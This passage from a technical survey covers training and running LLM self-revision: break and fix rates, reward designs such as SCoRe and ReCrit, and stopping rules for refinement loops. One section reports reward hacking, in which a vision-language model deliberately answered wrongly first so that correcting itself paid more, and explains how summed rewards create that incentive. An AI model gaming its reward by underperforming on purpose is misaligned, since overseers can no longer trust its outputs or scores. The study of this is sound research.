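
With revision prompts alone, removing the answer key eliminated nearly all the benefit of revising. Adding verification prompts preserved much more of the benefit, but the model's judgement improved only slightly, with the AUROC of its confidence rising from 0.72 to 0.74.

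The combined training worked less well on MATH500, where the model got 76.8% of problems right on its first attempt. Revision raised this to 85.6% using the answer key but lowered it to 76.2% using the model's own confidence. The stopping rule requires at least three attempts, so even a correct first answer goes through at least two revisions.

No experiment has compared neutral wording with wording that reveals the verdict using the same drafts and targets. The main argument for neutral wording is that a deployed reviser usually has no verdict to read.

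### A small sample data set

Zhang's KEEP or CHANGE format can be adapted for training. In this invented sample, every prompt contains the question, the draft, and then this instruction: "Check the draft. Reply KEEP if it is right, or CHANGE with a corrected answer if it is wrong."

| Question | Draft | Target reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 × 24 | 340 + 68 = 408 | 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68. KEEP |
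| 17 × 24 | 340 + 58 = 398 | 17 × 4 is 68, not 58. CHANGE: 408 |
| 17 × 24 | 480 − 72 = 408 | 20 × 24 is 480 and 3 × 24 is 72. KEEP |
| Greatest common divisor of 48, 72 and 40 | 8 | Dividing by 8 leaves 6, 9 and 5, which share no factor. KEEP |
| Greatest common divisor of 48, 72 and 40 | 4 | Dividing by 4 leaves 12, 18 and 10, which are all even. CHANGE: 8 |
| Greatest common divisor of 48, 72 and 40 | 24 | 24 does not divide 40. CHANGE: 8 |
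| When did Apollo 11 land on the Moon? | 20 July 1969 | The date is right. KEEP |
| When did Apollo 11 land on the Moon? | 20 June 1969, corrected from June 1968 | The year is now right, but the month is wrong. CHANGE: 20 July 1969 |

Half of the drafts are right, and each question appears with both right and wrong drafts. The third row uses an unusual but valid method, so the model can't treat unfamiliar working as a sign of error. The last draft shows signs of an earlier correction but still needs another. A real data set would need thousands of drafts from the expected source. All drafts of a question should go into the same set, either training or test.

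When a draft should stay unchanged, the training target is KEEP followed directly by the end-of-sequence token, and the software then returns the original draft. Because the model doesn't reproduce the draft, it can't introduce stray edits or lower its loss by copying. It could still learn to answer KEEP every time.

Reply length could also bias the model towards keeping drafts. If training averages the loss within each example, the word KEEP in a ten-word reply counts 20 times as much as the word CHANGE in a 200-word reply. There is no tested share of unchanged examples to copy, so a developer could train versions with, say, 25%, 50% and 75%, measure b and f for each on fresh drafts, and choose the version with the largest net gain for the expected workload.

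## Designing the reward

Reinforcement learning trains a revision model on its own choices rather than on fixed examples. The developer must set the reward for each of the four outcomes and for leaving the answer unchanged.

Two differences between the payments determine when a change is worthwhile. Let G be the extra reward for repairing a wrong draft instead of leaving it wrong, and let L be the reward lost when a right draft becomes wrong instead of staying right. If a kept draft earns the same as a revised one with the same outcome, revising raises the expected reward when (1 − p)fG is greater than pbL, or

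p < fG / (fG + bL).

This is the break-even rule with the developer's rewards in place of the real consequences. If G and L are equal, it reduces to f/(f + b), which is 0.34 for a reviser with Claude Haiku's rates (f = 0.196, b = 0.379) and 0.86 for one with f = 0.30 and b = 0.05.

### Reward for a right final answer

The simplest reward is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. G and L are both 1, so the threshold maximises accuracy, and a reviser that keeps a right draft gets the full reward. In principle, this reward doesn't encourage needless changes, but a model can get it without learning to revise.

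Kumar and colleagues used it to train Gemini 1.5 Flash on second attempts at mathematics problems. Both attempts became more accurate, but the gap between them did not grow, and the model soon stopped changing its answer. It had again collapsed to no change, this time without any fixed examples to copy. The researchers explain that a model can earn full reward either by repairing its first answer or by getting the first answer right and repeating it. Both strategies can score equally well on the training problems, but only repairing answers gives the model a revision skill it can use on new ones.

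The model's starting rates probably made the second strategy easier to find. Its break rate of 30% and fix rate of 10% give a break-even confidence of about 0.24, while 52.6% of its first answers were right. At that point most changes do harm, so training should discourage them. But a model that rarely changes an answer produces few repairs for training to reinforce. If a revision of a wrong draft succeeds 10% of the time, a group of eight attempts has a 57% chance of containing at least one success, compared with 8% if it succeeds 1% of the time.

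Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, found the same problem in a model that answers questions about images. The model wrote a first answer, a marker and a second answer in a single response. When they rewarded only a correct second answer, the two answers stayed nearly identical in accuracy throughout training. Even with a prompt that encouraged correction, fewer than 1% of training responses had a wrong first answer and a correct second one.

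### SCoRe's two stages

Kumar and colleagues' remedy, published in 2024, is called SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning). The first stage pays only for the second answer and uses a strong KL penalty to hold the first answers close to the original model's. Since the model can't earn more by improving its first answer, it has to improve the second. The next stage pays for both answers and adds a bonus to the payment for the second:

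bonus = α × (correctness of second answer − correctness of first answer),

where correctness is 1 or 0 and α (alpha) is a positive number, ideally above 1. A repair earns an extra α, spoiling a right answer costs α, and the bonus is zero if correctness does not change.

In one problem that the trained model corrected, a number n leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, and the task is to find the remainder when (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) is divided by 7. The model first reduced the product to 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 and wrongly gave the remainder as 1. On its second attempt, it replaced the 8 with 1, its remainder when divided by 7, and got 24, which leaves the correct remainder of 3.

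On 500 test problems, the trained model got 60.0% right on its first attempt and 64.4% after revision. Right-to-wrong changes fell from 15.8% of all problems in the original model to 1.4%, so the break rate (the share of right first answers that revision made wrong) fell from 30% to 2.3%. Wrong-to-right changes rose only from 4.6% to 5.8% of all problems. The fix rate (the share of wrong first answers that revision corrected) rose more, from about 10% to 14.5%, because there were fewer wrong first answers to fix.

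SCoRe raised accuracy after revision by 23 points over the original model. Of those points, 14.4 came from spoiling fewer right answers, 7.4 from better first answers and 1.2 from repairing more wrong answers. SCoRe therefore mostly taught the model to leave right answers alone, but unlike fine-tuning on right-to-right pairs, it did so without reducing repairs.

Repairs contributed more to the improvement in a test on code. Gemini 1.0 Pro, trained with SCoRe on a separate set of programming tasks, solved 86 of the 164 HumanEval tasks at first and 106 after revision. It repaired 25 incorrect programs and broke five correct ones, while the untrained model repaired 13 and broke eight.

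Kumar and colleagues also removed parts of the method, with these results on the mathematics problems:

| Version | Right at first | Right after revision | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| No bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| No first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| Fine-tuning on successful repairs in the second stage | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 |
| Training on first answers only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |

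The bonus added nine right answers out of 500, which could easily be chance, and the first stage added 15. It's clearer that some training on revision is necessary, because the model trained only to solve problems still lost accuracy when it revised.

SCoRe also outperformed independent sampling when both used the same number of solutions, a comparison that many studies of revision methods omit. With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote over independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while generating 16 first answers and 16 revisions of them raised it by 10.5 points.

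### What the bonus changes

Once a draft exists, the bonus does not affect whether it is worth revising. The second answer earns 1 if a right draft stays right, −α if it becomes wrong, 1 + α if a wrong draft becomes right and 0 if it stays wrong. The gain from fixing a wrong draft, G, and the loss from breaking a right one, L, are therefore both 1 + α, and the break-even confidence stays at f/(f + b). A larger α makes successes and failures count for more relative to the KL penalty, but in principle it does not make the reviser more or less cautious.

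The picture changes if the model also writes the draft and training adds up the rewards for both attempts. The total is

(1 − α) × first answer's correctness + (1 + α) × second answer's correctness.

When α is above 1, the first coefficient is negative, so a right first answer lowers the total reward. With α = 2, two right answers in a row earn 2, while a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3, so a model that can already solve the problem would get the most reward by answering wrong first and then correcting itself.

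This incentive disappears if training credits the first answer only with its own reward. The KL penalty may also limit its effect. Kumar and colleagues' model shows no sign of having learned to exploit the incentive on mathematics, since the accuracy of its first answers rose from 52.6% to 60.0%.

### A model that learned to answer wrongly first

Ding and colleagues observed this with a reward from an earlier method, which gives 1.0 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, 0.75 for two right answers, 0 for two wrong answers and −0.25 for turning a right answer into a wrong one. The reward equals the second answer's correctness minus a quarter of the first's. G and L are both 1, so the threshold is the same as for plain accuracy, but a right first answer lowers the reward by 0.25.

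After about 200 training steps, the model began to give wrong first answers on purpose. One question asks for the length of line AB, given that AC is 25 and the ratio of AB to AC is 2:5. The model calculated that AB is 10 and identified this as option B, but gave D as its first answer. After the correction marker, it repeated the calculation and answered B, earning a reward of 1.0 instead of 0.75. Training became unstable, and the model's overall reasoning eventually got worse.

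To fix this, the researchers kept the same rewards but changed which words they trained the model on. At first they used only the words after the marker, with a KL penalty to keep the first answers from changing much. Later they included the first answers too, but only in responses where both answers were right or both were wrong. Rewarding every word of a successful correction would also have reinforced the wrong first answer.

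They also made repairs more common by combining first and second answers from different responses to the same question. Eight responses give 64 combinations, from which they chose 16 for training, balancing right and wrong outcomes. The finished model averaged 71.7 on seven tests, compared with 70.7 for ordinary reinforcement learning with 16 responses per question. It averaged 69.8 without the initial stage and 67.4 without the recombined answers. These scores are for final answers, so they don't measure the break rate.

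Suppose a model revises its own work, and training adjusts its first answer as well as its revision. If a wrong answer followed by a right one gets a higher reward than two right answers, the reward encourages the model to get the first answer wrong on purpose. A developer can check for this in advance by comparing the two rewards. The problem doesn't arise when the drafts come from people or another model, because the reviser has no control over whether they are right.

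### Paying for the response to a challenge

*ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate reward for each outcome of a revision. Its models answered questions in chemistry, biology and earth science, received a randomly chosen critical, neutral or supportive comment, and answered again. The comments contained no information about the right answer, so a model could not learn that criticism always means it was wrong. The reward was 1.0 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.6 for staying right, −0.1 for staying wrong, and −1.0 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. Leaving an answer unchanged was therefore rewarded if the answer was right and slightly penalized if it was wrong.

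With these payments, G is 1.0 + 0.1 = 1.1 and L is 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6, so the threshold is

1.1f / (1.1f + 1.6b).

At Haiku's rates this is 0.26, compared with 0.34 under plain accuracy. For f = 0.30 and b = 0.05 it is 0.80, compared with 0.86. The reward counts a spoiled answer as about 1.5 times as bad as a missed repair, which makes the reviser somewhat more cautious.

ReCrit also rewards correcting a wrong first answer more than giving the right answer twice, but it applies most of its training to the second answer. Scores for first answers changed little, falling by at most three points on any test and rising on some.

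Average accuracy after the comment rose from 38.2% to 51.5% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 45.4% to 55.6% for one with 9 billion. But both models also changed right answers to wrong ones more often on all three tests. The worst case was the smaller model on the biology test, where these changes rose from 1.2% to 7.0% of all questions, a break rate of 29%. Repairs on that test rose from zero to 18% of questions, so the net effect was still strongly positive.

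Adding the components one at a time makes the cause of the extra damage clearer. These figures are percentages of all questions, averaged over the three tests for the larger model.

| Version | Right becomes wrong | Wrong becomes right | Right after the comment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 2.7% | 2.8% | 45.4% |
| Reward for a right final answer | 3.7% | 3.9% | 45.0% |
| Reward based on the four outcomes | 3.3% | 7.5% | 50.1% |
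| With the chosen weights | 2.2% | 7.3% | 51.2% |
| With more emphasis on the second answer | 1.7% | 8.1% | 53.0% |
| With a finalization model | 4.6% | 13.5% | 55.6% |

Up to the fifth row, the reward worked as Xu and colleagues intended, with fewer spoiled answers and nearly three times as many repairs. The finalization model in the last row is a separate fine-tuned model of the same size that reads the question and the earlier answers and chooses the final option. Xu and colleagues say its purpose is to put the answer in a consistent form, but it nearly tripled the spoiled answers and added many repairs, so it was probably solving some questions again. The fifth row therefore better shows the effect of the reward itself. The published percentages imply only 622 test questions in all, so differences of one or two points between versions could be due to chance.

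Raising the penalty for staying wrong from zero to 0.1 increased repairs from 3.5% to 5.1% of questions, but raising it to 0.4 sharply reduced repairs and increased spoiled answers. A larger penalty raises G, making changes more attractive. This explains the increase in spoiled answers but not the drop in repairs.

ReCrit also counts some slow responses as no-ops. To save time, training moves on once 75% of the second answers in a batch are finished, and treats the rest as if the model had kept its first answer. Waiting for all of them gave 56.4% accuracy, compared with 55.6% at the 75% setting and 53.6% at 60%.

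*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) starts from the concern that Qwen3-8B gave way too readily to a challenger, whether or not the challenger was right. The model ended on the right answer 53.3% of the time when it was right and the challenger was wrong, and 84.1% of the time when the challenger was right and it was wrong. The second figure looks good only because giving way happened to be correct.

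In one training method, a model answers a question, argues against its answer, judges whether the opposing answer is correct, and gives a final answer. It argues against its first answer whether or not that answer is correct, and it never sees the reference answer. A correct first answer earns 1 point. A correct final answer also earns 1 point, or 2 if the first and opposing answers were both wrong. A correct judgment earns 0.4 points. The model loses 0.5 points if it gives up a correct first answer, or if it rejects a correct opposing answer and ends up wrong.

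The equal penalties matter because penalizing a model only for giving up right answers would reward it for never changing its answer. Rewarding the first answer also closes the loophole that Ding and colleagues' model found, since a wrong first answer followed by a right one never scores higher than two right answers. When challenged by eleven frontier models, Qwen3-8B trained with this reward gave up 25 percentage points fewer of its right answers than ordinarily trained versions did, and Gemma-2 9B gave up 36 points fewer. A version trained with SCoRe gave in about as often as the untrained model, so learning to reconsider its solutions on its own does not necessarily help a model keep right answers when challenged.

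### Charging for needless revisions

The rewards described so far are the same whether the reviser leaves a correct draft unchanged or rewrites it and keeps the answer correct. Han and colleagues, whose fine-tuning data taught models to stop after confirming an answer, reward the two cases differently in the reinforcement learning that follows fine-tuning.

Their first stage gives a reward of 1 for a right first answer and 1 for a correct verdict on it. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of confirmed answers that were right rose from 50% after fine-tuning to 75%, averaged over the mathematics tests. The model became less likely to confirm wrong answers, but also less likely to confirm right ones, with the share of right answers it confirmed falling from 84% to 76%.

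The second stage pays 1 for a right final answer and adds a charge for each kind of revision. The charge is 0.1 for a repair, 0.3 for a revision that leaves a wrong answer wrong, and 0.5 for any revision of a right answer, whether or not it does damage. Not revising costs nothing. With these payments, revising is worthwhile when

p < (1.2f − 0.3) / (1.2f + b + 0.2).

The numerator is positive only if f is above 0.25. A reviser with Haiku's fix rate of 0.196 would therefore get the highest reward by never revising. With f = 0.30 and b = 0.05, the threshold is 0.10, so the reviser should change only drafts that are almost certainly wrong. This strongly favours no-ops and could cause collapse in a model that has not yet learned to repair drafts successfully.

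The final models averaged 48.0%, 39.8% and 34.3% over eight tests, each 0.7 to 1.3 points higher than the better of two ordinary reinforcement learning methods for that model. Qwen2.5-3B's responses on MATH500 were almost 50% shorter than those of common alternatives. Training in two stages also beat a single stage that rewarded only the final answer, but they differed in both schedule and reward, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the revision penalties.

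A penalty for needless revision can fail if the reward formula doesn't treat unrevised responses separately. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to revise while they reason, and uses a judge model to compare each response with ordinary responses to the same question. A response gains 1 if it is clearly better than their average, loses 1 if it is clearly worse, and loses 0.5 if it is about as good. The 0.5 penalty is meant to discourage needless revision, but the published formula has no separate case for a response that contains no revision. Such a response will usually be about average, so it would also lose 0.5, and the reward would not favor it over a needless revision.

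Their method still raised Qwen3-8B's average score over ten tests from 60.9 to 69.1 and shortened its responses by 41.6%. For comparison, the researchers also ran SCoRe themselves, which raised Qwen3-8B's score to 64.0 but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 55.9 to 48.2. They had less reason to tune a rival method well, but the result suggests that SCoRe's gains do not carry over to every model and task.

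### Rules against trivial edits

Developers sometimes worry about the opposite problem, that a reviser will earn reward for a trivial change, such as changing a comma. Liang and Liao (2026), in *ManimCode*, give zero reward to any revision nearly identical to the draft. Their model writes programs that draw educational animations, reviews frames from the video, and revises the program.

The rule is harmless when the draft program crashes, because returning it unchanged leaves it broken. In that case, a revision that runs earns between 0.75 and 1.25, depending on how well its video meets the request. When the draft already runs, a judge model compares the old and new videos twice, once in each order. The revision earns 1 if the judge prefers it both times, −1 if the judge prefers the draft both times or the new program crashes, and 0 if the verdicts are split.

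If the draft is a working program and the judge is reliable, zero is a reasonable reward for a no-op. Keeping the draft then gets a higher reward than damaging it and the same reward as a harmless rewrite. But training compares each revision's reward with the average of the other seven in its group. Suppose the draft is already good, and the judge slightly prefers three of the other revisions for their polish (+1 each), rates one worse than the draft (−1) and gives split verdicts on three (0 each). Their average is 2/7, or about 0.29, so the no-op counts as 0.29 below average, and training makes no-ops less likely.

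Judges are least reliable on close calls like these. Liang and Liao asked a person to compare 98 pairs of videos that another judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had scored. Excluding ties, the person preferred the higher-scored video in 79% of pairs whose scores differed by at least half a point on a five-point scale. When the scores differed by less than a quarter of a point, the rate was 29%, although that figure covers only 14 pairs.

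Early stopping limits the harm. A program skips the reviser if the reviewer gives its video an average score above 4 out of 5 and more than 3.5 on every measure, and a second review of different frames confirms the result. This rule applies in training as well as in use, so most drafts the reviser trains on have an apparent fault. If the reviewer scores a good program too low, that program goes to a reviser with little practice at leaving drafts unchanged.

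Reinforcement learning raised the share of requests that produced a working video from 88.6% to 96.6% on one test set and from 92% to 97% on another, but video quality hardly changed. The reward therefore mainly reduced crashes, and when a draft crashes there is no good version to keep. A safer version of the rule would withhold reward for a trivial edit only when the draft has a confirmed fault.

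### When plain correctness is enough

*ThinkTwice* (Jiao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) got good results with the simplest reward, which is given for right answers. Training alternates between two steps, both using this reward. The model first solves a batch of problems, then revises one randomly chosen solution to each problem several times. The instruction to revise doesn't indicate whether the solution is right.

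On the training problems, ThinkTwice's break rate fell to nearly zero in the second half of training, while its fix rate stayed above that of a model trained only to solve problems. That model's break rate remained more than five times as high as ThinkTwice's at its best. Most repairs came early, when many drafts were wrong, and later revisions mainly preserved right answers and made them shorter. The mix of right and wrong drafts changed during this shift, but the reward did not.

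The benchmark results are harder to interpret. After revision, Qwen3-4B scored 60.4% on AIME problems with ThinkTwice and 48.9% with ordinary training. These scores are pass@4, the chance that at least one of four answers is right, so revision can spoil a correct answer without lowering the score if another of the four is right. The untrained model also improved a lot with revision, from 29.2% to 45.3%.

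This success seems to conflict with ReCrit's results, where rewarding a correct final answer made almost no difference. The starting model is one likely reason. Qwen3-4B already benefited from revising, so training had plenty of repairs to reinforce, whereas ReCrit's larger model initially repaired only about 5% of its wrong answers.

Another reason may be how the two methods group their attempts. Both use group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores several attempts at a problem, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. In ThinkTwice, every revision in a group starts from the same draft. If one of eight revisions makes a correct draft wrong, its adjusted reward is −2.65 and the others get +0.38. ReCrit's rewards of −1.0 and 0.6 would give the same adjusted values, because subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation removes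 the difference in scale. Separate weights for the four outcomes would therefore not change the adjusted rewards in these groups.

In ReCrit, a group contains several first answers, some right and some wrong, each with its own revision. Under a plain correctness reward, a revision that keeps a right answer scores higher than one that fails to fix a wrong answer, even though the main difference between them is the answer they started with. The reward is a noisy signal of revision skill in such groups, so it can help to weight the four outcomes (right or wrong before revision, and right or wrong after).

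This also leaves unclear why accuracy rose by five points in the version in ReCrit's third row, before Xu and colleagues added the chosen weights. If that version used four weights of equal size, its reward was only a rescaled reward for a right final answer, and something else must explain the improvement. Having the model revise each draft several times, as ThinkTwice does, is a simpler way to separate the quality of the revision from the quality of the draft.

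### The payments compared

The table lists the rewards in each design, except those for correct formatting. The last two columns give the break-even confidence for a reviser with Haiku's rates and for one with f = 0.30 and b = 0.05.

| Reward | Right stays right | Right becomes wrong | Wrong becomes right | Wrong stays wrong | No-op | Haiku's rates | Better reviser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
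| Right final answer (Jiao and colleagues) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | By outcome | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| Kumar and colleagues, second answer | 1 | −α | 1 + α | 0 | By outcome | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| Kumar and colleagues, both answers | 2 | 1 − α | 1 + α | 0 | By outcome | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| Ding and colleagues | 0.75 | −0.25 | 1 | 0 | By outcome | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| Xu and colleagues | 0.6 | −1 | 1 | −0.1 | By outcome | 0.26 | 0.80 |
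| Abbasloo and Cheng, without the ruling | 2 | 0.5 | 1 or 2 | −0.5 or 0 | By outcome | 0.34–0.41 | 0.86–0.89 |
| Han and colleagues | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 1 if right, 0 if wrong | Never revise | 0.10 |
| Liang and Liao, working programs | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.86 |

In the Liang and Liao row, a "right" answer is a program with no fault worth fixing. The row also assumes that the judge recognises real improvements and damage. All the thresholds assume that training maximises the average reward as written. Dividing by each group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, changes how much each outcome counts.

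Most of these designs make the same drafts worth revising but differ in how strongly they reward success. If a developer knows how harmful each kind of error is and how large the penalty for an edit should be, the reward can include them directly. The model earns 1 for a right final answer, loses λ − 1 for spoiling a right draft, and loses c for every real edit. A no-op then earns 1 if the draft was right and 0 if it was wrong, and the threshold is (f − c)/(f + λb), the same as in the rule for unequal errors and penalized edits. A model that writes its own drafts also gains nothing by starting with a wrong one, because it loses c when it repairs the draft later.

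### Why rewards for abstention do not fit no-ops

A reward designed for abstention may not suit no-ops, even though both are ways of holding back. Abstaining leaves no answer to score, so a fixed reward makes sense. Suppose a model gets 1 for a right answer, loses w for a wrong one and gets 0 for declining to answer. Answering is then worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above w/(1 + w), which is 50% when w is 1 and 75% when w is 3.

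A no-op still returns an answer, which is the draft. If keeping the draft always earned 0, the reviser could avoid the penalty for a wrong answer by returning a bad draft, and would give up the reward for a right answer by returning a good one. The table shows the expected rewards when w is 1, f is 0.30 and b is 0.05.

| Chance that the draft is right | Revise | Keep, flat payment | Keep, paid by correctness | Decline to answer |
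| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | +0.77 | 0 | +0.80 | 0 |
| 60% | +0.38 | 0 | +0.20 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.14 | 0 | −0.60 | 0 |

With a flat reward for leaving a draft unchanged, the reviser scores highest by revising a draft that is probably right and leaving one that is probably wrong, the opposite of what it should do. Raising the flat reward doesn't help, because it increases the incentive to leave every draft unchanged, especially bad ones.

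When a no-op is rewarded according to the draft's correctness and abstention is a separate option, the model should keep the first draft, revise the second and decline to answer on the third. The penalty w then controls only how readily the model declines. If w were 3, the model should also decline on the second draft, because revision would give it only a 69% chance of being right, below the required 75%.

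## Limiting changes at run time and stopping refinement loops

A developer who can't retrain a revision model can still choose how many times it runs and which of its changes to accept. The easiest measure is to tell the model that it may leave the answer unchanged, but Gloaguen and colleagues found that this can also make a model miss real faults. The measures below work outside the model, by testing its output or by ending the loop.

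### Accuracy over several rounds

Suppose a reviser works on every draft in every round, and let Q(t) be the share of drafts that are right after t rounds. A share 1 − b of the right drafts stay right, and a share f of the wrong ones become right, so

Q(t + 1) = Q(t)(1 − b) + (1 − Q(t))f.

Accuracy stops changing when the reviser spoils as many drafts as it repairs. At that point Q × b equals (1 − Q) × f, which gives a limit of f/(f + b). This is also the break-even confidence, because both mark the point where the expected gain from revising is zero. The distance from the limit shrinks by the same factor each round:

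Q(t) = limit + (1 − b − f)ᵗ × (Q(0) − limit).

With Claude Haiku 4.5's rates, b = 0.379 and f = 0.196, the factor is 0.425. If 60% of drafts are right, accuracy falls to about 45% after one round (0.6 × 0.621 + 0.4 × 0.196) and 39% after two, and it approaches 34% with further rounds. The table shows projections for this case and three others.

| Rates | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Limit |
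| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f = 0.196, b = 0.379 | 60% | 45% | 39% | 36% | 34% | 34% |
| f = 0.196, b = 0.379 | 20% | 28% | 32% | 33% | 34% | 34% |
| f = 0.30, b = 0.05 | 60% | 69% | 75% | 79% | 83% | 86% |
| f = 0.30, b = 0.05 | 95% | 92% | 90% | 88% | 87% | 86% |

The limit doesn't depend on the starting accuracy, so a long enough loop erases the advantage of good first drafts. Individual answers also keep changing after accuracy levels off. At Haiku's limit, each round would still turn about 13% of all answers from correct to incorrect and fix another 13%.

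Using an answer key to protect correct drafts from revision makes b zero, so accuracy rises towards 100% over repeated rounds. At Haiku's fix rate, accuracy that starts at 60% would reach 87% after five rounds.

### Do the rates stay constant?

The formula assumes that b and f are the same in every round. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* tests it on eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama3-8B, and eight sets of tasks, though not in every combination. The researchers estimated both rates from a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the results. For Llama3-8B, they also set the starting accuracy to values between 0% and 100%, and accuracy always converged on the same figure. When they asked that model "Are you sure?" about GSM8K problems, its accuracy fell towards the limit.

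The direct evidence for constant rates comes from Llama3-8B alone. We might expect them for a single question, since the model sees only its latest answer and not the earlier rounds. But the rates differ between questions, so the averages change from round to round. Suppose half of the questions are easy, with a fix rate f = 0.8 and a break rate b = 0, and half are hard, with f = 0 and b = 0.5. Half of the drafts in each group are right. In the first round, the average fix rate is 40% and the average break rate is 25%. If these averages stayed constant, accuracy would approach 62%. But after that round most of the remaining wrong drafts are for hard questions, so the average fix rate drops to 9%. Accuracy rises from 50% to 57.5% in the first round, then falls back towards 50%.

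Later measurements show a similar decline. In *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-3B revise its answers to 200 GSM8K problems over five rounds. Its fix rate fell from 41.5% in the first round to 3.2% in the fifth, while its break rate stayed low. Accuracy rose from 74% to 87.5%, but would have reached about 94% had the rates stayed constant.

*SEPAL* (2026) reports a similar shortfall for a team of models that revises answers after criticism. The first round raised average accuracy from 72.6% to 75.9%, with a fix rate of about 24% and a break rate of about 4%. If those rates had held for four rounds, accuracy would have reached about 81%. It reached 76.3%, so 89% of the gain came from the first round. Between the first and fourth rounds, the total gain grew from 5.7 to 6.9 points on BoolQ but shrank from 4.0 to 3.3 on BBH, a set of hard reasoning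 tasks.

The formula is therefore a good guide to whether a loop helps or hurts at the start, but it tends to overstate what later rounds add. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found that the useful information a model gained from revising its own answers levelled off immediately. Showing it a stronger model's answer sometimes helped, but only in the first round.

### Forced rounds

*Feedback Over Form* (McAndrews, 2026) compared a revision loop that ended as soon as a program passed its tests with one that ran for three rounds whatever the result. Models with 1 to 3 billion parameters wrote programs for the 164 HumanEval tasks, software ran the tests, and a reviser received the program and any error message.

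| Writer and reviser | Right at first | Net change in forced rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Right drafts broken | Right after three rounds with stopping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, then Llama 3.2 3B | 69 | −6, −7, −22 | 62% | 99 |
| Llama 3.2 3B for both | 76 | −7, −9, −13 | 43% | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, then Llama 3.2 3B with an error analysis | 78 | −10, −14, −14 | 58% | 102 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B for both | 132 | −7, −10, 0 | 14% | 136 |

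In 11 of the 12 forced rounds, the reviser broke more programs than it fixed, and in the other it broke as many as it fixed. With stopping, the same models solved between 4 and 30 more tasks than at first. The table's results come from single runs, which can be several tasks above or below the average. Over five runs, Llama 3.2 solved an average of 76.6 tasks at first and 94.0 with stopping.

The stopping rule used the same tests that decided the final score, so the loop stopped early only when a program would be scored as correct. A real project's tests miss some faults, so a loop that stops when they pass will sometimes return a wrong program. Even with perfect tests, the reviser was good at only some repairs. On HumanEval, it fixed half to two-thirds of the programs that crashed because they used an undefined name, but at most about a quarter of those that ran and gave a wrong result.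 An error message identifies the undefined name, but a wrong result doesn't show what caused it.

Larger reasoning models can also get worse. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) repeatedly gave gpt-oss-20b its own previous solution and asked for a new one. Its accuracy, averaged over 16 runs, declined gradually over the rounds. The accuracy of a majority vote over independent solutions by the same model improved steadily, so extra computation helped when the model didn't see its earlier attempts.

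To find out why, the researchers showed eleven models one wrong draft and told them to check it before solving the problem. Because every draft was wrong, a model's accuracy in this test is its fix rate. On ten problems from AIME 2024, gpt-oss-20b scored 51.9% from scratch and 17.5% when shown the wrong draft. The strongest models' scores hardly changed on the same problems. GPT-5 went from 88.8% to 88.1%, and Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 98.8%. However, GPT-5 lost six points on another competition, HMMT 2025.

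The wrong drafts also influenced the structure of the models' new solutions. In the Game of 24, players combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24, and a solution can be drawn as a tree. When the models could see a wrong draft, their solution trees were more similar to the draft's tree than when they wrote from scratch. Telling the models explicitly that the draft was wrong did not remove the effect.

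One remedy that needs no training is to filter the draft first. The model writes a general plan without seeing the draft, then uses the plan to select the draft's useful steps. On GPQA, gpt-oss-20b scored 47.0% from scratch, 16.9% when shown a wrong draft and 43.7% after this filtering, although the instructions also differed slightly. Cheng and colleagues separately fine-tuned the model to reuse drafts it had confirmed and start over after rejecting one. Its AIME 2024 score with a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, but it became worse at using correct drafts. If a check rejects a draft, it may be simpler to request a new answer without showing the old one.

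### Checking a change before accepting it

A loop can also run the reviser freely and accept only some of its changes. If a check accepts a share g of repairs and a share h of harmful changes, the effective fix rate is gf and the effective break rate is hb. The new break-even confidence is gf/(gf + hb), so a check helps most when it blocks far more harmful changes than repairs.

The strongest check is usually a test whose errors are largely independent of the model's. The software should run this test on the draft first. If the draft passes and nobody has reported another fault, the software should return it unchanged. If the draft fails, the reviser writes a new version, which replaces the draft only if it passes the test.

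Where no test exists, a judge model can compare the draft and the revision in both orders, with the revision replacing the draft only if the judge picks it both times. Using both orders removes the effect of a judge that favours whichever version comes first. Liang and Liao used this two-way comparison as a training reward, but it also works at run time.

Here is what these two checks could do for a reviser with Haiku's rates when 60% of drafts are right. The hypothetical test passes 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and the hypothetical judge picks the right version 80% of the time, whichever version comes first.

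| Check | Effective b | Effective f | Accuracy after one round | Break-even confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 37.9% | 19.6% | 45.1% | 0.34 |
| Test on the draft and the revision | 0.4% | 14.9% | 65.7% | 0.98 |
| Both orders, with unrelated errors | 1.5% | 12.5% | 64.1% | 0.89 |
| Both orders, with the same errors | 7.6% | 15.7% | 61.7% | 0.67 |

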